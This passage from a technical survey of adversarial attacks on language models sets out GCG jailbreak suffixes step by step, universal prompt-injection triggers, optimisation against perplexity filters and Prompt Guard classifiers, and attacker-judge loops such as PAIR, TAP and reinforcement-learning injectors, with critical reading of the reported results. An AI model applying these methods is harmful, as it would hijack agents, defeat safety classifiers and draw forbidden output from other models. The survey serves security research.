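|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | 4.31 | 3.13 | 10.09 | 10.05 |
| Change letters | 17.76 | 18.87 | 14.60 | 16.58 |
| Add characters at the end | 3.87 | 5.51 | 8.85 | 10.37 |
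| Use synonyms | 1.38 | 6.44 | 3.23 | 6.76 |
| Delete words | 4.88 | 6.20 | 5.31 | 8.41 |
| Insert neutral words | 21.69 | 33.66 | 9.67 | 13.36 |
| Append a username | 22.36 | 25.75 | 13.70 | 15.23 |
| Paraphrase | 10.41 | 39.18 | 9.57 | 14.96 |
| Change the syntax | 17.55 | 48.87 | 11.75 | 16.99 |

With few-shot examples, single edits succeed between about 7% and 17% of the time on average. If the nine edits succeeded independently of one another, the chance that all of them failed on a sentence would be the product of their failure rates:

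0.8995 × 0.8342 × 0.8963 × 0.9324 × 0.9159 × 0.8664 × 0.8477 × 0.8504 × 0.8301 ≈ 0.30

If the nine edits succeeded independently of each other, at least one would succeed on 70% of the sentences. The paper reports 48%, so several edits tend to succeed on the same sentences. The nine rates add up to 1.13 successful edits per sentence, or an average of 2.3 for each vulnerable sentence. SST-2 shows the same pattern, with 90% expected under independence and 75% observed. The paper's examples include an SST-2 sentence, a sarcastic offer of Enron shares, that GPT-3.5 called positive after one edit added a smiley and again after another deleted words.

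The most likely reason is that some sentences were borderline cases for GPT-3.5 from the start. The experiments used OpenAI's default settings, which choose tokens partly at random, so the label of such a sentence may change without any edit. Xu and colleagues report no control in which GPT-3.5 labelled the unedited sentence nine times, so it is unclear how much of the 48% came from the edits and how much from asking again.

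The repeated attempts also make the comparison with AdvGLUE uneven. AdvGLUE supplies fixed texts that were built on other models and transferred to GPT-3.5, while the ensemble tries nine versions on GPT-3.5 itself and keeps whatever works. AdvGLUE does have the advantage that its automatic examples are already tuned against other classifiers. But no single edit reaches AdvGLUE's average of 25.51%, so the ensemble's lead depends on having several attempts, and the results do not establish that asking a model for one rewrite works better than using one AdvGLUE example. The 48% figure is relevant to a spammer who can send nine versions of a message, but with a single attempt the figure is 17% at best.

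### Whether the correct label survives

The request's two conditions conflict. The sentiment of a film review is part of its meaning, so a negative review cannot really become positive and keep its full meaning. A model that follows the second condition literally will write a more favorable review, but the attack works as intended only if the new wording misleads a classifier and not a person.

In one published example, an SST-2 sentence complains that a film has almost nothing to interest an audience and is an endurance test. GPT-3.5's rewrite calls the endurance test "exhilarating". In another, the original sentence jokes that a director may have to turn to robbery to pay for his next film, and the rewrite says that his ski mask may provide the means to finance it. A reader could fairly call the first rewrite mixed and the second neutral.

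An automatic filter cannot reliably catch such changes. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) computed a BERTScore of 0.964 for two sentences that differ mainly in whether a project was a complete success or a complete failure. That score is above every threshold that Xu and colleagues used. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rated the similarity of the same pair as 1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

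The results for each type of edit also raise doubts about SST-2. With few-shot examples, changing the syntax succeeded on 48.87% of SST-2 sentences but on only 9% to 13% of items in the other test sets. Paraphrasing succeeded on 39.18% of SST-2 sentences and on 6% to 12% of items elsewhere. These two edits give the model the most freedom, and the limit on changed words does not apply to them. If rewriting alone confused GPT-3.5, these edits should have succeeded more often on the other tasks. A simpler explanation is that one added adjective can change a review's sentiment but rarely changes whether two questions mean the same thing.

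BERT's results also hint that some rewrites changed the correct label. When given GPT-3.5's rewrites, a BERT model trained on SST-2 changed its answer on 78.42% of the sentences it had originally labelled correctly, slightly more than GPT-3.5 did. The two very different classifiers may share a weakness, but they may also agree because the new label is right.

Paraphrasing can change a sentence's label even when the model isn't asked to change it. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), experts classified sentences by how offensive they were, before and after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them. Of the polite sentences, 87.1% kept their class, compared with 37.9% of the derogatory and 15.6% of the taboo ones. Xu and colleagues report no human check of this kind, so an unknown share of the 75.23% success rate on SST-2 comes from the model correctly labelling sentences whose true label had changed.

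### Trying the rewrites on other models

Xu and colleagues also tested whether rewrites made for one model worked on another. GPT-3.5's rewrites had a success rate of 64.91% on Llama 2 7B and 73.84% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 48.34% on GPT-3.5 itself. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-3.5 is more robust. However, the attack can succeed more easily here than in an ordinary transfer test, because they try all nine rewrites again on the new model and count a success if any of them works.

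The attacking model's skill at rewriting seems to matter more than whether it is attacking itself. GPT-3.5's rewrites fooled Llama 2 7B 64.91% of the time, compared with 50.82% for Llama 2 7B's own. Llama 2 7B's rewrites fooled GPT-3.5 38.15% of the time, not far below the 42.54% that GPT-3.5 achieved against itself without few-shot examples. Later methods such as Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) use a separate model as the attacker.

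The transfer results for rewrites made by Llama 2 7B and tried on Llama 2 13B are unusable, because they match the results of the direct attack on the 13B model to two decimal places on all six test sets. The appendix describes two different experiments, which are unlikely to agree so exactly, and the final conference version repeats the figures without explanation. The appendix also breaks down AdvGLUE++ results by type of task instruction, and those for one MNLI test set are identical to those for QNLI. A copying error is likely, but the paper does not show whether it affects the transfer result, the direct attack, or both.

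### Later tests of small rewordings

Sultana and colleagues repeated the few-shot ensemble on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, two strong models from 2024. They removed the fidelity filter, a change that should have helped the attack. Their five datasets covered spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. The ASR ranged from 0% to 1.15%, the highest being one success in 87 attempts.

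Better models probably explain part of this fall from 48%, but the tasks also changed. Sultana and colleagues chose clear cases, such as severely toxic comments and statements that fact-checkers had rated as blatantly false. Two typos do not make an obvious scam look honest, but they may more easily change a model's answer on SST-2, which contains many sarcastic or mixed sentences. Their comparison of attacks includes no GLUE task, so it cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of different tasks.

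Rewriting with fewer restrictions worked much better on the same models. In Sultana and colleagues' own attack, the model explains what makes a text look like spam or hate speech, writes instructions for removing those features, and rewrites the text. It also scores how similar the result is to the original, and the cycle repeats up to eight times. The ASR was 47% to 97% on GPT-4o and 61% to 100% on Llama 3 70B.

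Many of these successes may not be classifier errors, because the rewritten text may no longer be hateful or false. For hateful posts, the instructions amounted to removing the hateful language, and Sultana and colleagues found on inspection that the rewritten posts were less aggressive. In another case, the rewrite changed a false claim that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee into a claim that he had supported it. The problem is smaller for spam, because a completely reworded message can still get the victim to call the scammer's number.

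In 2025, Deniz and colleagues tested more than 50 models on older adversarial examples from AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ and reported that GPT-4o still struggled with prompts based on MNLI. The labels are open to doubt here too. One AdvGLUE question they reproduce asks about eating "precisely in advance for dinner", and a person might not be sure whether it matches a question about eating dinner earlier.

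Ordinary paraphrasing can also change a model's answers, even when no attacker chooses the worst version. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion weights lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers reworded multiple-choice questions from the ARC benchmark. Some paraphrases turned wrong answers into right ones. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covers 120 tasks and five models, and lists sentiment analysis among the tasks that rewording can hurt most, with a potential loss of 4.83%. The same kind of change could help one model and harm another.

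*PSF-Med* (2026) measured how often medical models that read images changed their answers when a question was reworded. The rate differed elevenfold between models on the same benchmark. Simple word substitutions changed the fewest answers. Switching between asking whether a finding was present and whether it was absent changed the most, even when the meaning stayed the same. The similarity of the two versions' embeddings barely predicted which answers would change (correlation −0.09), so a high similarity score is weak evidence that a rewording won't affect the model's answer. The success-and-failure pair shows that it is also weak evidence of unchanged meaning.

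Larger models also showed the effect. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open models with 70 to 120 billion weights on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish. When the researchers scored each answer by its best paraphrase instead of its original wording, the gap between the two languages narrowed. Part of the gap therefore came from the phrasing of the answers rather than the models' knowledge.

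## Gradient search against text-generating models

An attack on a classifier succeeds whenever the label is wrong, but a chatbot or an agent can respond in many ways, most of them useless to an attacker. The attacker therefore chooses a target output, such as the opening of a forbidden answer or a command that sends an email, and looks for an input that makes it likely. The loss is again −log P(t | x), where t is now the target output, and the attacker uses its gradient to rank token swaps, as in the gradient PromptAttack.

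Earlier automatic searches of this kind had not reliably broken chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) succeeded with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Most later gradient attacks on text-generating models build on GCG.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG was first used as a jailbreak. It searches for a suffix that makes the model comply when added to a user's harmful request. Zou and colleagues chose a target output that opens by agreeing to help and repeating the request, because they expected that a model that began this way would usually continue. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because the model could comply in many other words. A single agreeable word would be too easy a target because a suffix could also produce it by changing the subject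 to something harmless.

The search needs the model's weights and works as follows:

1. Start with a suffix of 20 filler tokens.
2. Run the model forward and backward once on the request, the suffix and the target. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors estimates the effect of putting any vocabulary token in any of the 20 positions.
3. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in loss.
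4. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists and run the model on each to compute its exact loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 single-token swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and each round tests 512 of them. After 500 rounds, the search has computed 500 gradients and tested 256,000 candidates, and the testing takes up most of the running time. In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 candidates always replaces the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

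AutoPrompt works almost identically, except that it picks one position before each round and runs all 512 tests there. GCG spreads the tests over all 20 positions, about 26 for each, so a position with no useful swap wastes few of them.

Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. An attack counted as successful in the first column if the model produced an exact harmful string, and in the other columns if it made a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request.

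| Model | Method | Exact string (100 cases) | One suffix per request (100 cases) | One suffix for 25 requests | The same suffix on 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

GCG finds one suffix for many requests by adding up the gradients and losses across them. It starts with a single request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. On Llama 2, the shared suffix worked on 84% of new requests, while separate suffixes worked on 56% of the requests they were made for. A shared suffix has to rely on something more general than the peculiarities of one target sentence, which a search on a single request may exploit. The shared search also used more computation, because it scored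 each candidate on up to 25 requests.

Zou and colleagues then tested suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, against closed models they could access only as ordinary users. On 388 requests, the best short suffix had an ASR of 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the bare requests. When a request counted as a success if any of four suffixes worked, the figures rose to 86.6% and 46.9%, though the paper's text gives 87.9% and 53.6%. By the same measure, the ASR on Claude 2 was only 2.1%. The suffixes may have transferred better to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT outputs.

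### Why a low loss does not guarantee success

The attacker wants the model to comply, but the loss measures only how likely one particular text is. Suppose the target has 16 tokens, the average length of the exact strings in Zou and colleagues' test. The model gives 15 of them a probability of 0.99 and one a probability of 0.3, while a different token in that position has 0.6. The average loss per token is only 0.085, but a model that always picks the most likely token will choose the different token and may then refuse. A model may also comply in different words even when the loss on the target is high.

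For jailbreaks, the search also targets only the opening of the answer, and *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* shows how much this can matter. Its search method, a variant of GCG that maintains several different suffixes, reached an ASR of 100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat when a program checked the replies for particular phrases. The figure was 42% when GPT-3.5 judged whether the replies were harmful. Many replies avoided a refusal but had nothing to do with the request. An older gradient method, PGDC, scored 99.8% on Vicuna by the first measure and 1.5% by the second. GPT-3.5 can misjudge replies, but its errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

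An attack can get worse on other models while its loss is still falling. When Zou and colleagues tracked one search for 500 rounds, success on closed models rose during the first half and then declined, while the loss on the open models kept falling slowly. The later swaps apparently fitted the attack to details of the open models that the closed ones did not share.

A string can also fail on the model it was built for, because the search manipulates token IDs while the attacker has to deliver text. The target model's tokenizer splits that text again and may split it differently. For example, a search might place the tokens "un" and "able" side by side, but the tokenizer may encode the resulting text as the single token "unable". The model then receives a sequence that the search never tested, with a different loss.

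An attacker can catch such cases by converting each candidate to text and back into tokens, and rejecting it if the token IDs change. This check covers only the string itself, and in a web page or an email, the first and last tokens may merge with neighbouring characters. A program that strips spaces or line breaks may also change the tokens. The risk is greatest for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker often does not know what text will surround the string.

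Different tokenizers also complicate attacks on several models. Zou and colleagues could add gradients from Vicuna variants directly because these models share one vocabulary. If the vocabularies differ, corresponding gradient entries refer to different tokens, so the gradients can't be added directly.

### From jailbreaks to reusable injections

A jailbreaker writes the whole request and can optimize a suffix for it. Someone who plants an injection in a document usually knows neither what the user will ask nor what else the prompt will contain. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, addressed this by searching for one string S that works across N instructions and M pieces of data:

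minimise over S: Σₙ Σₘ −log P(tₙₘ | Iₙ, Dₘ, S)

Here Iₙ is an instruction, such as a request for a summary, Dₘ is a text it applies to, and tₙₘ is the output the attacker wants for that pair. Hofer and colleagues later used the same kind of sum for agents.

The target can differ from pair to pair, which lets the attacker pursue three kinds of goal. With a static goal, the model gives everyone the same reply, such as a false security warning. With a semi-dynamic goal, it prints the attacker's text and then does the user's task. Dynamic goals are the hardest for a user to notice. The model works the attacker's message into its reply to the user's request, for instance by claiming that it cannot summarise an article until the user sends personal details.

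Liu and colleagues found that GCG converged slowly on this problem and added momentum, which means that each round also uses the gradients of earlier rounds:

Gₜ = gₜ + δGₜ₋₁

where gₜ is the new gradient. They set δ to 1, so Gₜ is simply the sum of all gradients so far, and a swap has to look good over many rounds to rank highly. The string had 150 tokens, and the search ran for 1,000 rounds with 256 candidates in each. With five training examples, it succeeded about 50% of the time on average over seven tasks and the different goals, while hand-written injections almost never worked. The only victim was Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the attacker had its weights.

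A string of this kind has the attacker's goal built in, so a new goal requires a new search. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) separates the goal from the learned string. The attacker writes an instruction, called the payload, in plain language and surrounds it with a learned string of tokens, called the trigger. One trigger has 15 tokens before the payload and five after it. The same trigger should work with any payload.

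No fixed target sentence works for every payload, so Pasquini and colleagues use the victim model to generate the targets. If the payload asks for a poem about rain, they first give the model that request alone and record its poem. They then hide the same payload inside a different task and search for the trigger that makes the recorded poem most likely. The loss gives more weight to early tokens because a model that starts on the payload's task tends to continue with it. In a 100-token answer, the fiftieth token counts about a quarter as much as the first.

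To make the triggers general, they drew payloads from a set of about 50,000 instructions and built prompts from parts that can be combined in about a million ways. They also placed each wrapped payload at a random point in a harmless passage. The search followed GCG but changed several tokens at once in the early rounds, and it usually needed 150 to 250 rounds.

They added constraints for systems that retrieve documents. Such systems split a document into chunks and pass on only the ones that best match the user's question. The triggers contain no line breaks, so the software is less likely to separate a payload from its trigger. The search also favoured triggers that changed the embedding of the surrounding passage least.

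Pasquini and colleagues attacked four open models with white-box access: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. They tested the triggers on 100 prompts and payloads that the search had not used. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was about 95%, and across their targeted attacks the triggers improved on hand-written ones by 200% to 500%. Some of the triggers resembled chat-template markers or the comment signs of programming languages, although the researchers had barred the search from using the exact markers. This suggests that the models partly rely on how a passage looks to decide whether it contains instructions.

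### Optimized strings and templates in long documents

The hand-written injections in these comparisons were mostly variations on telling the model to ignore its instructions, but later tests included better ones. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted injections in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens to raise a paper's review score, get a job applicant shortlisted, put a link into an email summary or get a code change approved. The table gives the ASR in per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without defences, with 100 synthetic documents per task. The combined template joins several older tricks, and the authority template is written as if it came from someone in charge, such as a conference's organisers.

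| Task | No attack | Combined template | Authority template | GCG, one separator for all documents | GCG, separate search per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Résumé screening | 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email summary | 0 | 25 | 70 | 71 | 81 |
| Code review | 13 | 33 | 87 | 87 | 92 |

GCG's reusable separator, a string that links the document to the injected instruction, did no better than the authority template. Searching separately for each document gained 11 points on email and 5 on code. With 100 documents, the margin of error can reach almost 10 points either way, so the 5-point gain may be due to chance.

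Even the larger gain is uncertain. Elsewhere in LongPIBench, the authority template succeeds 97% of the time on email and 94% on code against what is supposedly the same undefended model. All four rates reported there match the results for another model, Qwen3-8B, in the main comparison, so Liu and colleagues may have copied the wrong row. If the higher rates were right, the template would beat GCG. The template also needs no access to the model. On GPT-5.6, it succeeded 61% of the time on average, compared with 8% without an attack.

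Geng and colleagues found that GCG was weaker than templates on an undefended model. When the model had to summarise news articles containing injections, GCG succeeded 63% of the time, the combined template 86%, and the bare instruction 80%. Against SecAlign++, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, GCG succeeded 86% of the time, the template 37%, and the bare instruction 20%. Gradient search therefore seems to help most where simple injections usually fail.

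The same pattern appears in *FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about the computation and memory that gradient search requires. In a long document, the model has to reprocess thousands of unchanged tokens for every candidate. Computing the gradient also takes two to four times as much memory as running the model forward, because the software has to store intermediate values.

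FlashRT saves computing resources by approximating both the candidate scores and the gradient. To score a candidate, it updates the calculation for only about a fifth of the text after the injection, choosing the passages that receive the most attention from the target output. To compute the gradient, it uses a random fifth of the surrounding document and draws a new sample if 100 candidates in a row bring no improvement. An inexact gradient does limited harm because it only proposes candidates, but an inexact score can send the search in the wrong direction, so FlashRT chooses the passages for scoring by attention rather than at random.

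Wang and colleagues compared FlashRT with nanoGCG, a refined implementation of GCG, on 50 questions or summaries from each of three datasets. They had improved nanoGCG for the comparison by adding restarts and better choosing how many tokens to change at once. The attacks targeted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 30 learned tokens on each side of an instruction telling the model to give a wrong answer. The documents averaged about 9,000 to 18,000 words.

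| Dataset | Template, ASR | Improved nanoGCG | FlashRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32% | 94%, 92 GB, 70 min | 94%, 42 GB, 16 min |
| NarrativeQA | 60% | 98%, 169 GB, 45 min | 98%, 54 GB, 17 min |
| GovReport | 6% | 100%, 88 GB, 19 min | 100%, 36 GB, 9 min |

FlashRT was about two to four times as fast as the improved version, at the same success rate. The paper's headline speedup of up to seven times is relative to ordinary nanoGCG, which also succeeded less often (80% to 88%).

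The savings made it possible to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, a large open model trained to resist injection, on four H100 graphics processors. With documents of at most 16,000 tokens, FlashRT succeeded 72% to 96% of the time, compared with 0% to 6% for the template. Each attack still took 33 to 79 minutes on average and used about 220 GB of memory. The attacker also knew the user's question and the whole document, which an outsider often would not know.

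Researchers have also started to automate work on the algorithms themselves. Wang and colleagues mention the use of coding agents such as Claude Code to evaluate and improve variants of GCG. The task suits an agent because each code change produces a loss that a program can compare with the previous one.

All these searches need the model's weights, but a vendor's fine-tuning interface may also reveal the loss. In *Fun-tuning* (2025), Labunets, Pandya and colleagues used such an interface to attack Google's Gemini models. The attacker submits candidate injections as training examples, each paired with the target output, and sets the learning rate so low that the model barely changes. The reported training losses then show which candidates come closest to producing the target. The attacker doesn't need weights or gradients, but does need access to fine-tuning as well as prompting.

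### Perplexity filters and the cost of fluency

Strings from GCG usually look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to reject text with high perplexity. This is easier for a short chat message than for a long document. Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens, of which 60 belong to an optimized string. If ordinary tokens have an average loss of 3 and the optimized ones an average of 9, the string raises the document's perplexity only from 20.1 to 20.8. The string alone has a perplexity of about 8,100. A filter therefore has to examine short stretches of text, but a strict filter would also reject some tables, program code and lists of names, which can be hard to predict too.

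The attacker can respond by adding a fluency term to the loss, as Xu and Wang did in LinkPrompt. This adds little computation if the attacker measures fluency with the victim model, which already calculates the probability of each token in the string. The main drawback is that the search has fewer useful swaps to choose from, which generally weakened LinkPrompt's triggers. Those triggers were aimed at classifiers, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a model that writes text.

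Trained detectors had mixed results against GCG in Geng and colleagues' tests. When PIGuard screened the articles, GCG succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 36% for the combined template and 54% for the bare instruction. GCG's odd wording probably made it easier for PIGuard to detect. When PromptGuard screened the articles, GCG still succeeded 56% of the time.

Those strings were not designed to evade a detector. Wang and colleagues tested how much harder the attack becomes when the strings must also get past Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta. They added a term to the loss that rewards strings the classifier labels as safe. Because the classifier and the target model have different tokenizers, the term could affect the choice between candidates but not the gradient. On MuSiQue, FlashRT's success rate fell from 94% to 92%, and the average time rose from 16 to 26 minutes.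 On GovReport, the success rate fell from 100% to 74%, and the average time rose from 9 to 38 minutes. The template did not get past the classifier on any of the three datasets.

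## Attacks written by a second language model

An attacker who cannot run a gradient search can have a second language model write the attack, observe the target's response and try again. The PromptAttack method based on rewriting made each edit separately, while later methods feed each failure back to the attacking model.

### The loop of attacker, target and judge

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a jailbreak method that uses three models: an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker writes a prompt meant to draw out forbidden content, the target answers it, and the judge classifies the answer as a jailbreak or a failure. After a failure, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and produces a new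 prompt. The attacker's input includes the whole history, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so earlier failures cannot make it more likely to refuse.

PAIR runs 30 of these exchanges in parallel for up to three rounds each, so it makes at most 90 queries per request. On 100 harmful requests, the attack success rate (ASR) was 88% on Vicuna-13B, 73% on Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. It was 4% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3% on Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% on Claude 2.1.

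Starting more separate attempts contributed more to success than refining each one. Most successes came in the first or second round, and in runs of more than 50 rounds the attacker model began to repeat itself. Removing the written assessment lowered success on Vicuna from 93% to 87%, but the full method, apparently unchanged, scored 88% in another of the paper's tests, so the assessment may have made little difference.

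The judge's errors affect both the search and the reported score. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 examples. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but wrongly flagged 16% of the failures as jailbreaks. Chao's team chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, which wrongly flagged only 7% of the failures but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. False alarms matter because the search stops at the first answer the judge flags. If every answer had an independent 7% chance of a false alarm, 90 queries would almost certainly produce at least one. The chance must be much lower for clear refusals, since Llama Guard flagged none of Claude 2.1's 9,000 answers, so the risk lies in borderline answers.

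### From a chain to a tree

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes four new versions of every prompt kept from the previous round.
2. An evaluator model deletes versions that no longer ask for the original information.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
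4. If no answer scores 10, TAP keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores, along with their histories.

With ten rounds, TAP can send the target up to 340 prompts, though it usually stops much earlier. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 94% of 50 requests with an average of 16 queries, compared with 78% and 40 queries for PAIR. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on only 60% of requests and needed an average of 116 queries.

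Mehrotra and colleagues removed parts of the method in tests on GPT-4 Turbo, where full TAP scored 84% with 22.5 queries. Without step 2, it scored 72% and used 55.4 queries. Off-topic prompts waste queries and can fill all ten places, pushing out every useful prompt. With one new version per prompt instead of four, TAP scored 48%, even though the researchers ran it 40 times per request and counted any success. Those runs averaged 33 queries per request, although 40 chains of ten rounds could have used 400. A single-branch chain ends as soon as the evaluator deletes its only prompt, which probably happened often. Branching therefore helps partly because the search can continue after a bad rewrite.

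PAIR needs only the text of the answer and a yes-or-no verdict, while TAP also needs grades to rank the failed prompts. If the target gives the same refusal every time, the prompts get equal grades and TAP chooses arbitrarily which ones to keep. Either method can also search for prompt injections if the judge checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

### Asking the target to compare two inputs

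A judge can only estimate from the outside how close the target came to complying. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead got this information from the target itself, using only its text replies.

Asking the model for a confidence score did not work. Zhang and colleagues gradually altered a picture of a dog and asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose internal scores they could check, to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that the picture contained a dog. It mostly answered 0, 5 or 95, which was too coarse to register small improvements. Asking it which of two pictures was less likely to contain a dog worked better. It sometimes rejected a useful change, which only slowed the search, and it accepted counterproductive changes only when the two pictures were nearly equal.

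For prompt injection, the search adds a suffix to the attacker's instruction and replaces a random stretch of the suffix with random tokens. It then prompts the target model to choose the version more likely to trigger the unwanted action, keeps that version and repeats. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), which is the percentage of cases in which the model called the tool the attacker wanted. The roughly 56 cases were adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents that use tools.

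| Target | Before the search | Search using token probabilities | Search using comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1 | 61.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6 | not available | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8 | not available | 62.5 |

On the two GPT models, the results with and without token probabilities differ by one case, so hiding the probabilities gave little protection. The rise from the first column to the last also reflects the many versions the search could try. The rows are not a fair ranking of the models, because Zhang and colleagues used different injection wordings for different models and added a defensive system prompt to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5. The attacker must also be able to query the model directly, which someone who can only email an agent cannot do.

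In jailbreak tests on GPT-4.1 mini, a search that asked the model to compare prompts succeeded on 98% of requests, while a search using probabilities succeeded on 56%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a comparison question looks less harmful than a direct attempt to make the model agree. But GPT-4o mini refused to compare jailbreak prompts, so the search had no signal to guide it.

The image tests used 57 photographs that every model had recognised correctly. The search could change each pixel by up to 32 of its 255 brightness levels and succeeded if the model denied that the object was there. The resulting images are adversarial examples, not prompt injections. With up to 1,000 queries, search by comparison alone succeeded on between 5.3% of the images (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) and 50.8% (GPT-4o mini). It was more useful as a second stage, after images had been prepared on three open CLIP models,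 which match pictures with captions. The prepared images fooled Claude Opus 4 in 31.6% of cases, and further search by comparison raised this to 64.9%. Making a model report a specific wrong object was harder. Attempts failed on the Qwen and Llama models, but comparisons raised success on GPT-5 mini from 70.1% to 79.0%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way, but their image results only partly support this. The success rate rose from 21.0% on the Qwen model with 7 billion weights to 47.4% on the one with 72 billion, but it fell from 45.6% on Claude Haiku 3.5 to 26.3% on the larger Claude Opus 4. The smallest Qwen model always picked the first image, whichever order the two came in, so the attack requires a model with some minimum ability.

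### Training the attacker by reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP leave the attacker's weights unchanged and start afresh on every request. Reinforcement learning instead updates the weights, so each attempt affects later ones. The attacker model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every attack text it could write for a given task. Each text it writes earns a reward, usually 1 if the target carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it does not. Training then makes texts with higher rewards more likely.

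A common training method samples a group of K texts for the same task and computes an advantage for each:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Texts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each failure is −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, where s is the success probability of one attempt:

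1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

For eight attempts, this probability is 57% when s is 10%, but 0.8% when s is 0.1%. Against a strong target, nearly all the computation may therefore go into groups of attempts from which the attacker learns nothing.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, address the problem by also rewarding promising failures. In their method, AutoInject, GPT-4o mini compares each new suffix with the best one so far. The probability it gives to the new suffix being better becomes part of the reward:

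R = α·r_sec + β·r_util + γ·r_pref

Here r_sec records whether the injection worked, r_util records whether the agent still completed the user's task, and r_pref is the result of the comparison. The three terms are weighted by α, β and γ. Two failed suffixes can now earn different rewards, although the difference depends on GPT-4o mini's estimate about another model.

The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Chen and colleagues trained it separately on each pair of a user task and an injected task, using up to 260 queries to the target per pair. The table shows the ASR in per cent on AgentDojo, measured on 949 pairs for the first three targets and 144 banking pairs for Claude.

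| Target | Best of six hand-written templates | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.60 | 58.00 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.48 | 47.97 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.60 | 11.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, with an added filter | 5.69 | 12.59 |

AutoInject could try hundreds of suffixes on each pair, whereas a template is a fixed text. To measure how much the extra tries contributed, Chen and colleagues tested the attack on banking tasks without the training or the comparisons. On GPT-4.1 nano, the weaker target, sampling suffixes from the untrained policy succeeded 90.51% of the time, close to the full method's 97.69%. On GPT-5 nano, the stronger target, learning about doubled the success rate, from 17.36% to 36.57%.

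GPT-5 nano completed the user's task 90.20% of the time under attack but only 80.41% of the time without one. Choosing among many runs may also explain this difference, because the search rewarded suffixes that left the user's task intact and so could pick runs in which the agent happened to do well.

AutoInject also succeeded 21.88% of the time on a hard subset of tasks against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to resist injection, while the best template succeeded 3.12% of the time. These percentages match seven and one successes out of 32. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before acting, which the benchmark cannot handle. Chen and colleagues suggest that training agents to seek confirmation before sensitive actions may be an effective defence.

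### A curriculum of stronger targets

Yin and colleagues addressed the problem of missing rewards by changing the order of the targets. Their attacker was a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, and their main targets were Luna and Terra, two models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The attacker never succeeded when they trained it directly on either target with PISmith, an earlier reinforcement-learning method.

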